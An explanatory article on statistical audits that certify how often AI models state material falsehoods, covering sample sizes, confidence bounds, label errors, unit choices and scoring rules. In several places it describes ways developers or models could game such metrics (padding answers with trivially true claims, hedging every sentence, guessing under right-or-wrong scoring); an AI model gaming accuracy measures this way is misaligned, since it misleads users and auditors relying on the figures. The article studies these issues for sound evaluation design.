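# Statistical audits of how often language models state falsehoods

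## What a falsehood-rate certificate claims

A falsehood-rate audit is a statistical check on how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, states things that are not true. The auditor takes a sample of the model's answers, checks the facts in them, and works out how high the model's overall rate of falsehood could plausibly be. If that figure lies below a limit fixed beforehand, a certifier can vouch for the system. The certificate might read:

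> At most 1% of this assistant's responses contain a material falsehood, at 95% confidence.

Behind each part of that sentence lies a decision that the certifier has to make and publish.

### The sentence, part by part

*This assistant* has to mean one configuration, a particular model version with its settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions the operator gives the model before the user's first message) and any search tools it may use. An auditor treats a model that looks up last week's election result and the same model answering from memory as two systems, because their error rates may be quite different even though they share a brand name.

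*Responses* depend on who is asking and what they ask about. Suppose an assistant gives a materially false answer to 5% of questions about medicines and to 0.2% of all other questions. Among the general public, where perhaps 2% of questions concern medicines, its overall rate is about 0.3%, well within the limit. In a pharmacy, where half of the questions concern medicines, the same assistant has a rate of 2.6%.

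The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already pursued a company, Workado, over a gap of this sort. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing on general-purpose content had put the figure at 53 percent, close to chance. According to the complaint, the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. Workado had therefore advertised a figure that may hold for one kind of text as if it held for every kind, and a chatbot's falsehood rate could easily be misused in the same way. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.

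In an audit, a *falsehood* is a factual claim that the checking procedure finds to be false, whether or not the model had learned the correct answer. A falsehood is *material* if it is serious enough to mislead a reader on something that matters to the question. In an answer about how much paracetamol an adult can take, a wrong dose is material, but a wrong year for the drug's first sale probably isn't. The certificate is based on the number of responses that contain a material falsehood, so an answer with four counts the same as an answer with one.

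Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software writes clinical summaries for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, "hallucination" being the trade's word for output that is incorrect or misleading. To interpret that figure, a hospital would need to know what counts as severe and whether the rate is per 100,000 summaries, sentences or patients. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive, and the two sides settled in September 2024. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises such a metric during the next five years, it must either disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or engage an independent auditor whose findings support the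 claim. The agreement did not resolve whether the advertised figures were accurate. The state thought they were "likely inaccurate", while Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, as Healthcare Dive reported.

*At most 1%* is the threshold, the highest falsehood rate at which the certifier may issue a certificate. An assistant that answers a million questions a day could give 10,000 materially false responses daily and still meet it. Statistics can't determine whether that is tolerable, because it depends on what people use the assistant for.

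Readers misunderstand *at 95% confidence* more often than any other part of the claim. The 95% describes the auditor's method, which is explained below. It doesn't mean that 95% of the answers are true, or that there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant is under the limit. That chance would also depend on how good the assistant looked before anyone tested it.

### Where the idea comes from

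The proposal to hold AI systems to public standards of truthfulness goes back to *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues. Showing that a person lied requires showing what they believed and intended, and there is no agreed way to do this for a language model. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed judging a system by what it says rather than what it intends. Their standard asks AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are, roughly, false statements that a system ought to have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They regarded this as a generalisation of lying that is easier to assess. To apply the standard, they wanted some institutions to certify systems before deployment and others to adjudicate negligent falsehoods afterwards.

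They were more tentative about measurement. They presented their proposals as initial and said that significant work remained to develop both clear standards and institutions able to judge adherence to them. They also worried that political interests might capture the evaluation system and use it for censorship or propaganda.

A certificate with a numerical limit is one way to implement the pre-deployment half of the scheme, and it is stricter than the original in one respect. A falsehood rate includes errors that a negligence standard would excuse because no system of the day could have recognised them. The rate is easier to determine than negligence, since the auditor needn't ask what the system could have known, but a high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

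*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that certification has another weakness. A certifier aims to require truth but actually requires whatever its own adjudication process finds credible, and developers will find it most efficient to optimise for that. The reply calls this a textbook case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If the checkers settle every dispute by consulting one encyclopedia, a model that repeats the encyclopedia's mistakes won't be marked down for them.

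I don't think the objection defeats the idea of a certificate, but it does limit what one can honestly claim.

The audit measures how often its own procedure labels a model's statements false, so the certifier has to show separately that those labels are correct. Keeping the test material away from developers also helps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of independent model evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

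### From a sample to a bound

Nobody can fact-check everything an assistant writes, so an auditor checks a sample. Suppose the assistant produces ten million responses in a month and the auditor checks 1,000 of them. The ten million responses are the population, and the share of them that contain a material falsehood is the true rate, which no one observes. The share of the 1,000 that contain a material falsehood is the auditor's estimate of the true rate.

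Suppose the true rate is 0.8%. A sample of 1,000 responses should then contain about 8 bad ones, but the count depends on which responses the auditor happens to draw. Most samples would contain between 3 and 14, which gives estimates from 0.3% to 1.4%, so the same assistant could appear far below the limit or clearly above it. This variation, called sampling error, goes in both directions and shrinks as the sample grows.

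To certify a rate below 1%, the auditor needs an upper confidence bound below 1%, not just an estimate, because a sample can by chance contain fewer falsehoods than the true rate would predict. If an assistant's true rate is exactly 1%, an auditor who checks 100 of its responses has a 37% chance of finding no falsehoods, so finding none is poor evidence that the rate is lower. With 299 responses, that chance drops to just below 5%, and it is smaller still if the true rate is higher. Finding no falsehoods in 299 responses therefore puts the 95% upper confidence bound just below 1%.

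The 95% upper bound is the rate above which a sample as good as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates such bounds for tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful output. Zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%, so neither result shows that the rate is zero.

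The 95% on the certificate means that if the auditor repeated the whole audit many times with fresh samples, the upper bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. In the rest, the bound would be too low by chance, and some of those audits would pass a system that should have failed.

### Why more data does not cure bias

Bias is an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. An auditor who samples only responses that users marked as helpful will tend to miss answers that users noticed were wrong. Drawing another sample the same way, even one ten times as large, reproduces the problem.

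The table gives the result of three audits of different sizes. In each, the checkers find material falsehoods in 0.8% of the responses.

| Responses checked | Responses found to contain a material falsehood | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | about 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | about 0.96% |
| 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% | about 0.85% |

If the checkers are right every time, every audit in the table except the smallest has a large enough sample to justify the certificate. After the smallest audit, a falsehood rate of 1.4% is still plausible, which is too high to certify.

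If the checkers miss half of the bad responses, the true rate is 1.6%, well over the limit, but the figures in the table stay the same. The model is still refused a certificate after the audit of 1,000 responses, which happens to be correct. With 10,000 responses, the extra data leads to a false certificate, and with 100,000, the false certificate comes with a narrower margin and an even more reassuring bound.

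*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), first released as *Are We There Yet?*, compares three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. One, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, a Census Bureau survey had about 75,000, and an Axios-Ipsos poll had about 1,000. The two larger surveys both overestimated uptake relative to the benchmark. A truly random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so anyone who judged the Facebook survey by its size alone would have thought it almost exact. The paper describes a general pattern, called the Big Data Paradox, in which a larger dataset shrinks the confidence interval and magnifies the effect of the bias.

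The pattern recurred in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a survey with a median sample of 25,000 and one with 2,700 against the government's vaccination records. The larger survey's error averaged 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. The smaller survey was not very accurate either, so a modest sample size does not guarantee quality.

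This may only partly carry over to AI audits. A survey of 1,000 people can estimate vaccination rates reasonably well because vaccinated people are a large share of the population. Material falsehoods at a rate near 1% are rare, so 1,000 checks may well be too few to certify anything, as the first row of the table shows. A certifier needs a sample that is both large and high in quality.

### What an audit has to get right

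For the certificate to mean what it appears to mean, three conditions have to hold:

1. The auditor has made enough checks.
2. The questions resemble those of the use that the certificate names.
3. The labels (the verdicts of "true" or "false" on what the model wrote) are right, or the auditor has corrected for their errors.

An auditor can check the first condition with arithmetic. A 1% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 299 checks with no material falsehoods, and stricter limits require far more. To support a rate below 1 per 100,000 at the same confidence, Pieces would have needed roughly 300,000 checked outputs with no severe hallucinations. The other two conditions are harder to check because the usual calculation of the bound assumes them. An auditor could violate both and still certify "95% confidence" without making an arithmetic error.

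The second condition depends on which population the sample represents. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the institute's publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test includes only some of those questions, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST illustrates the methods with 22 models on three well-known benchmarks.

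Even generalized accuracy is not enough for a certifier, because it covers only questions like those in the test. If the test consists of graduate-level science problems and the public mostly asks about rashes, tenancy law and what to cook, a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy describes the wrong population of questions. The certifier also has to connect the sample to real use, ideally by drawing the test questions from that use.

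The third condition matters more as auditors hand the checking over to other AI systems, which can label thousands of responses cheaply but make mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) formally distinguishes a model's true failure rate from the rate that an imperfect AI judge reports. Overlooking falsehoods lowers the reported rate, and objecting to true statements raises it. The paper's method estimates the judge's error rates from a small calibration set, then adjusts the pass mark to allow for those errors and for the uncertainty in the estimate. Without this adjustment, the certificate only bounds how often the judge objects, which may differ from how often the model is wrong.

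## Deciding what counts as a falsehood and what it is divided by

An auditor can calculate a falsehood rate per claim or per response, and the two measures can rank assistants differently. Suppose one assistant writes short answers with 5 factual claims each, 2% of them false, and another writes long answers with 40 claims each, 1% of them false. The second assistant has half the first's falsehood rate per claim. But if errors occur independently, 33% of its answers contain at least one falsehood, compared with about 10% of the first assistant's.

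Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. The certifier has to choose it before collecting any data, because a developer who can choose it afterwards will publish whichever rate looks better.

### Claims, responses, conversations and users

Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could count falsehoods per claim, per word, per question answered or per conversation. Claims and responses need the most care, because people easily mistake one rate for the other. Suppose the auditor samples *n* responses, and response *i* makes *Mᵢ* factual claims, of which *Fᵢ* are false. Then:

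> claim-level rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)
>
> response-level rate = (number of responses with Fᵢ ≥ 1) / n

The auditor chooses *n*, but both totals in the claim-level rate depend on which responses land in the sample. The rate is therefore a ratio of two random totals, and its uncertainty comes from the variation between responses. Writing *r* for the estimated rate and *m* for the average number of claims per response, the usual large-sample approximation is:

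> standard error of r ≈ s / (m√n), where s is the standard deviation of Fᵢ − rMᵢ across the responses

An auditor who checks 20,000 claims from 1,000 responses can't treat them as 20,000 independent trials. A response that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and date of death all wrong. The normal approximation is also unreliable when the sample contains only a handful of falsehoods, as it usually does near a 1% limit.

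Another measure is the average share of false claims per response. If one response has 1 false claim out of 2 and another has none out of 98, the claim-level rate is 1% but the average share is 25%.

Converting a claim-level rate into a response-level rate requires an assumption about how errors cluster. If every response contains 20 claims, 1% of claims are false, and errors are independent, about 18% of responses (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one falsehood. The share would be only 1% if the falsehoods all fell in responses where every claim was false, and 20% if no response contained more than one. To bring the response-level rate down to 1% with independent errors, a developer would need a claim-level rate of about 0.05%, or one false claim in 2,000. An assistant whose claims are 99% accurate may therefore get something wrong in nearly a fifth of its responses, although some of those errors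 may be immaterial.

A developer can also easily lower the claim-level rate without removing any falsehoods. An answer with 10 claims, one of them false, has a rate of 10%. If the developer trains the model to add 90 obviously true claims, such as that aspirin is a medicine, the rate falls to 1%, but the reader still receives the same false statement. Evans and colleagues warn of this incentive and suggest using several measures together.

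Splitting an answer across several turns can lower the response-level rate, although padding it can't. If the assistant spreads those 20 independent claims over four turns of 5 claims each, each turn has a 4.9% chance of containing a falsehood, while the whole conversation still has an 18% chance. A certifier who counts responses should therefore also publish the average length of responses and conversations, so that a change in format isn't mistaken for a gain in truthfulness.

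The rate per user is higher still. If errors are independent, someone who reads 100 responses from an assistant that just meets the 1% limit has a 63% chance of seeing at least one material falsehood.

### Which responses belong in the total

People also ask assistants to write poems, fix code and shorten emails. Suppose 40% of an assistant's responses make no factual claim, and 1% of all its responses contain a material falsehood. The rate among responses that do make factual claims is then 1.7%, so the assistant passes if the rate is calculated over all responses and fails if it is calculated over only those with factual claims. The example certificate covers all responses, which is simple to explain, but an assistant's rate can then improve just because more people ask it for poems.

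Abstentions raise a similar problem. An assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of a research paper by its staff and a Georgia Tech co-author, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

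| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it answers almost three times as many questions incorrectly. The gap narrows when errors are divided by answers given instead of by all questions, though an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini is still more likely to be wrong than right. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

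Falsehoods can be counted as a share of all questions, which measures how often the assistant misinforms people, or as a share of answers given, which measures how far people can trust an answer once they have it. The audit can estimate either rate if the certifier also publishes the abstention rate.

Some published "hallucination rates" are calculated only from questions on which the model should abstain. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models the names of 200 bacteria that don't exist and counted any classification as a hallucination, which produced rates from 0.5% to 92%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the rate as how often a model answers when it should have abstained, so in its test without supporting evidence, even a correct answer from memory would count as a hallucination.

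Such tests can show whether a model declines when it should, but their results can't be compared with a falsehood rate measured over ordinary traffic. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

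*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, explains why a model might answer nearly everything. Part of the argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

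Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual tests discourage this, because a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing, even when it guesses a birthday at odds of 1 in 365. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded scale on which "I don't know" might still score below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

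"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. Applying that penalty to the SimpleQA figures gives o4-mini −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, although neither model was told about the penalty.

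*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports the same group's test of part of the argument. The researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt and adapted the method to it, every model's score improved at every penalty they tried. The experiment establishes that caution can lower a model's score on an accuracy leaderboard, but not that developers have rejected cautious models for that reason. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

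Other researchers have questioned how much changing the scoring would achieve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers by repeating common human misconceptions as well as by guessing at random. A penalty for guessing gives a model little reason to withhold a wrong answer if it assigns that answer high confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) cites a different explanation, that training on human feedback rewards fluent, assertive answers regardless of how benchmarks are scored.

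Stating a target may not be enough either. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models on stated targets did not make them behave differently at different targets. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a decision rule to Gemma 27B's abstentions and found that the model weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as heavily as the instructed threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold.

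*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training can make a model's confidence match its results more closely, and that a small model can do about as well at this as the leading ones.

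Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ threefold in how often they misinform people, so a certifier can't use accuracy to measure the falsehood rate. This is true whatever causes models to guess, so the certifier doesn't need to determine the cause.

### Hedges, omissions and claims nobody can check

Suppose an assistant writes, "I think the bridge opened in 1931, but I'm not sure," and the bridge opened in 1932. If the auditor counts this as a falsehood, the assistant scores no better than if it had stated the wrong date with certainty. If the auditor excuses every hedged statement, a developer can lower the falsehood rate by adding "possibly" to each sentence. Evans and colleagues would permit any statement that carries enough caveats, and they expect developers to avoid overdoing it because too many caveats irritate users. That may be true in a competitive market, but a certifier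 shouldn't rely on it.

A workable rule is to excuse a false claim only when a hedge applies to that claim and would prompt an ordinary reader to check it. Under this rule, a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes does not excuse any errors. The certifier can also publish the rate with hedged errors included, to show how much the rule changes it.

A dry day doesn't make a forecast of a 90% chance of rain false, so numerical confidence should be treated separately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.36 if given with 60%. This rewards honest uncertainty, but an average Brier score is not a falsehood rate and can't support a claim that at most 1% of responses contain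 a material falsehood.

An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. Someone asks how much paracetamol they can take with a cold remedy, and the assistant gives the correct daily maximum but doesn't mention that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol. A checker who goes through the answer claim by claim will find nothing wrong. Evans and colleagues left misleading truths out of their basic standard because they thought the broader notion too vague to enforce. The example certificate leaves them out too, and the certifier should state this prominently, especially for medical or legal use. Auditors can still count serious omissions separately. However, they should treat "the only risk is nausea" as a factual claim, since "only" makes it false if there are other risks.

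Whether an ambiguous claim is false can depend on how readers interpret it. The claim that Mount Everest is the world's biggest mountain is true by height above sea level but false by volume. Evans and colleagues propose weighting each interpretation by how likely a listener is to adopt it. An audit that needs a yes-or-no label can use the most likely interpretation, provided the instructions to checkers make this clear.

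Stories written at a user's request and opinions, such as that a film is dull, are not factual claims. An assistant that flatly states that minimum wages never reduce employment has made a factual claim, but one on which economists disagree. Checkers could label it false because it is overconfident, or set it aside as unresolved.

Unresolved claims can determine an audit's result. Suppose checkers find material falsehoods in 6 of 1,000 responses and can't reach a verdict on another 20. The estimate is 0.6% if none of those 20 contain a material falsehood and 2.6% if all of them do. Dropping them from the total gives 0.61%, but that apparent precision depends on assuming that the hardest cases contain falsehoods at the same rate as the rest. A strict certifier counts unresolved responses as false when computing the upper bound, which also gives the developer a reason to supply evidence.

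### Weights for severity and audience

A plain count gives every falsehood the same weight. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and counting it as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a larger *a* puts more weight on blatant falsehoods. Two half-truths weigh as much as one complete falsehood when *a* = 1, and eight do when *a* = 3.

The formula measures distance from the truth, which isn't the same as harm. A drug dose that is wrong by a factor of two may be closer to the truth than an invented film plot, but it is far more dangerous. Kalai and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that overestimating a lift's capacity limit is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student.

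The example certificate gives material falsehoods a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. This discards differences in severity but keeps the result a simple proportion. The minimum of 299 clean responses for a 1% limit would not apply directly to an average of severity scores, which is not a proportion.

Audience size can matter even more when an operator shows the same generated answer to many people, as a search engine might. Suppose a service has 1,000 stored answers: 990 have 10 readers each, and 10 have 10,000 readers each. Five of the answers are materially false, so the rate per answer is 0.5%. If those five are among the popular answers, about 45% of all views show a falsehood. If they are among the less-read answers, about 0.05% do. To estimate the rate per view, the auditor divides the views of false answers by all views, or samples views directly. In a private chat, where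 each response usually has one reader, the two rates are nearly the same.

### What to fix before sampling

The certifier should write down and publish the following before drawing any responses:

- the configuration, the period and the body of use that the rate describes
- the unit, and the exact point at which one response or conversation ends
- the total, including whether it contains abstentions and responses with no factual claims
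- the test for a material falsehood, with worked examples near the line
- the rules for hedged, ambiguous, disputed and fictional statements, and for omissions
- the treatment of claims that checkers can't resolve
- any weights for severity or audience, with the formula
- the figures to publish beside the main rate, such as the abstention rate and the average number of claims per response
- the threshold and the confidence level

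## How many checks it takes to bound a rare error

The numbers in this section are based on the assumption that each check is an independent random draw from the traffic named in the certificate and that the checkers' labels are always right. Real audits meet neither condition exactly, because errors cluster and checkers make mistakes, so the numbers are closer to minimums than to recommendations.

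### When the checks find nothing

If a share *p* of all responses contain a material falsehood, a randomly drawn response is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Solving for *n* instead gives the number of clean checks that a threshold *p* requires:

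> n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% threshold this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to the 299 checks given earlier. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and confidence levels.

| Threshold | Clean checks at 90% | Clean checks at 95% | Clean checks at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
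| 0.001% | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the limit on the error rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many checks, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost −3, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred," Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it holds for more than 30 patients.

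Hanley and Lippman-Hand use the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate, so the new agent could still have been much more dangerous.

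### When the checks find something

Clopper and Pearson published the exact method for non-zero counts in 1934. If the auditor finds *k* bad responses, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample of *n* would contain *k* or fewer with probability 5%. For one bad response, the equation is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of finding no errors, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. Spreadsheets and statistical packages can solve the equation for any *k*. For rare errors, the answer is close to a fixed numerator divided by *n*.

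| Bad responses found | Approximate 95% upper bound | Checks needed for a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 |

One bad response in 473 therefore supports the same certificate as none in 299. But the auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. Suppose she plans 299 checks, but extends the sample to 473 if she finds exactly one bad response, and passes the assistant if she finds no more. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would then have about a 7.6% probability of passing, up from 5%.

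Even a good assistant will also often fail a test that requires 299 checks with no bad responses. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing. A larger sample that allows some failures gives such an assistant a better chance, but the number of checks needed depends heavily on how close its rate is to the limit. If the checkers find bad responses at a rate of 0.5%, about 1,200 checks bring the upper bound below 1%. At 0.8% it takes roughly 7,000, and at 0.9% roughly 28,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to AI policies trained by trial and error, similarly reports that the required sample size grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold.

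Many software packages report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% above the upper end instead of 5%. For 299 clean checks the upper end is 1.2%, so an auditor who uses that figure will refuse a certificate that the one-sided bound supports. Supporting the same certificate with a two-sided interval takes 368 clean checks. Either method is defensible if the certifier names it beforehand.

### Why the usual error bar fails

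The error bar that most people learn first comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. It puts the upper bound at the estimate *r* plus a multiple of the standard error:

> r + 1.645 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If the checkers find no falsehoods, *r* is zero, so the standard error and the upper bound are also zero. The formula gives this bound even after only ten checks, which are too few to show that an assistant never states a falsehood.

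The formula also fails when the count is small but not zero. For one bad response in 300, it gives an upper bound of 0.88%, which passes a 1% limit, while the exact bound is 1.57%. An auditor using this formula with 300 checks would certify an assistant after finding either zero or one bad response. An assistant whose true rate is 1% produces such a sample about 20% of the time, so the actual confidence is about 80% rather than the stated 95%. With 1,000 checks, the false certification rate is still about 7%.

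In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the standard confidence interval on simulated language model evaluations. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so few simulated models had an error rate near 1%, where the interval does much worse.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method. The Wilson interval also relies on the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the estimate. A candidate rate of 1% has a non-zero standard error even if the sample contains no failures, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate was before the audit, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, then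 after *k* failures in *n* checks the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and its 95th percentile is the upper bound.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider wider than necessary. That is reasonable advice for comparing models on a benchmark, but a certifier needs to limit false certifications. The one-sided Wilson bound falls below 1% after only 268 clean checks, and an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 6.8% chance of passing that test. Wilson intervals have about the right coverage on average, whereas Clopper-Pearson keeps the chance of a false certification at or below 5% whatever the true error rate is. A certificate that promises 95% confidence should therefore use Clopper-Pearson.

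With the even prior, the Bayesian bound needs 298 clean checks, so in practice it matches the exact bound. Other priors can give very different bounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reanalysed the data on the contrast agent and its 167 patients. Priors that statisticians regard as neutral gave upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's known risk gave 0.11%.

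Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should openly include what they already know in the prior. That is good advice for someone making their own decision, but in a certificate it would let a developer with a strong enough prior pass with very little evidence. The exact bound is therefore the better main figure to report, and readers can combine it with their other beliefs.

They also warn that using an upper bound from any method as an estimate in further calculations can make the result too high or too low. The newborn daughter of one of the researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. Averaging separate bounds can also give a much looser bound than pooling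 the checks. If ten topics each make up a tenth of the traffic and each has 300 clean checks, averaging the ten bounds gives 1%, but pooling the 3,000 checks gives 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding of pessimism among the shortcomings of the rule of three.

### How far a clean result should move belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the preprint by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is some value *p* or that it is a lower value *rp*. A clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

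> [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Suppose an assessor thinks that error rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 520 prompts without an error, she should assign about 93% probability to the lower rate. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would raise her probability for the lower one only from 50% to 56%, because both rates would usually produce few or no errors in 520 prompts.

When *r* is one half, shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The shift required depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. An assessor who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1%.

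A test that finds one failure can still be evidence for the lower of two candidate error rates. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output in 520 favours 0.5% by almost seven to one, because a 1% rate predicts about five. The exact upper bound for one failure in 520 is 0.91%, which also falls below 1%.

Kaur then assumes a budget of 100,000 trials and calculates the rate of harm below which a clean result would not even double the odds in favour of safety. That rate is ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

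The boundary depends on the choices behind it. If the assessor requires a tenfold shift, it rises to 4.6 in 100,000. If the safer hypothesis is a tenth of the higher rate instead of half, it falls to about 0.8 in 100,000. It is also inversely proportional to the budget. The conclusion that direct testing stops working somewhere near one in 100,000 is therefore more reliable than the exact boundary.

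The preprint applies the calculation to eight published test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound the rate at 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. Most of the suites are also too small to compare models reliably. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has half that, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

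The only fact this audit uses about each suite is its size, and the harm rates are assumptions. One suite measures whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so the results shouldn't be read as a ranking.

### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

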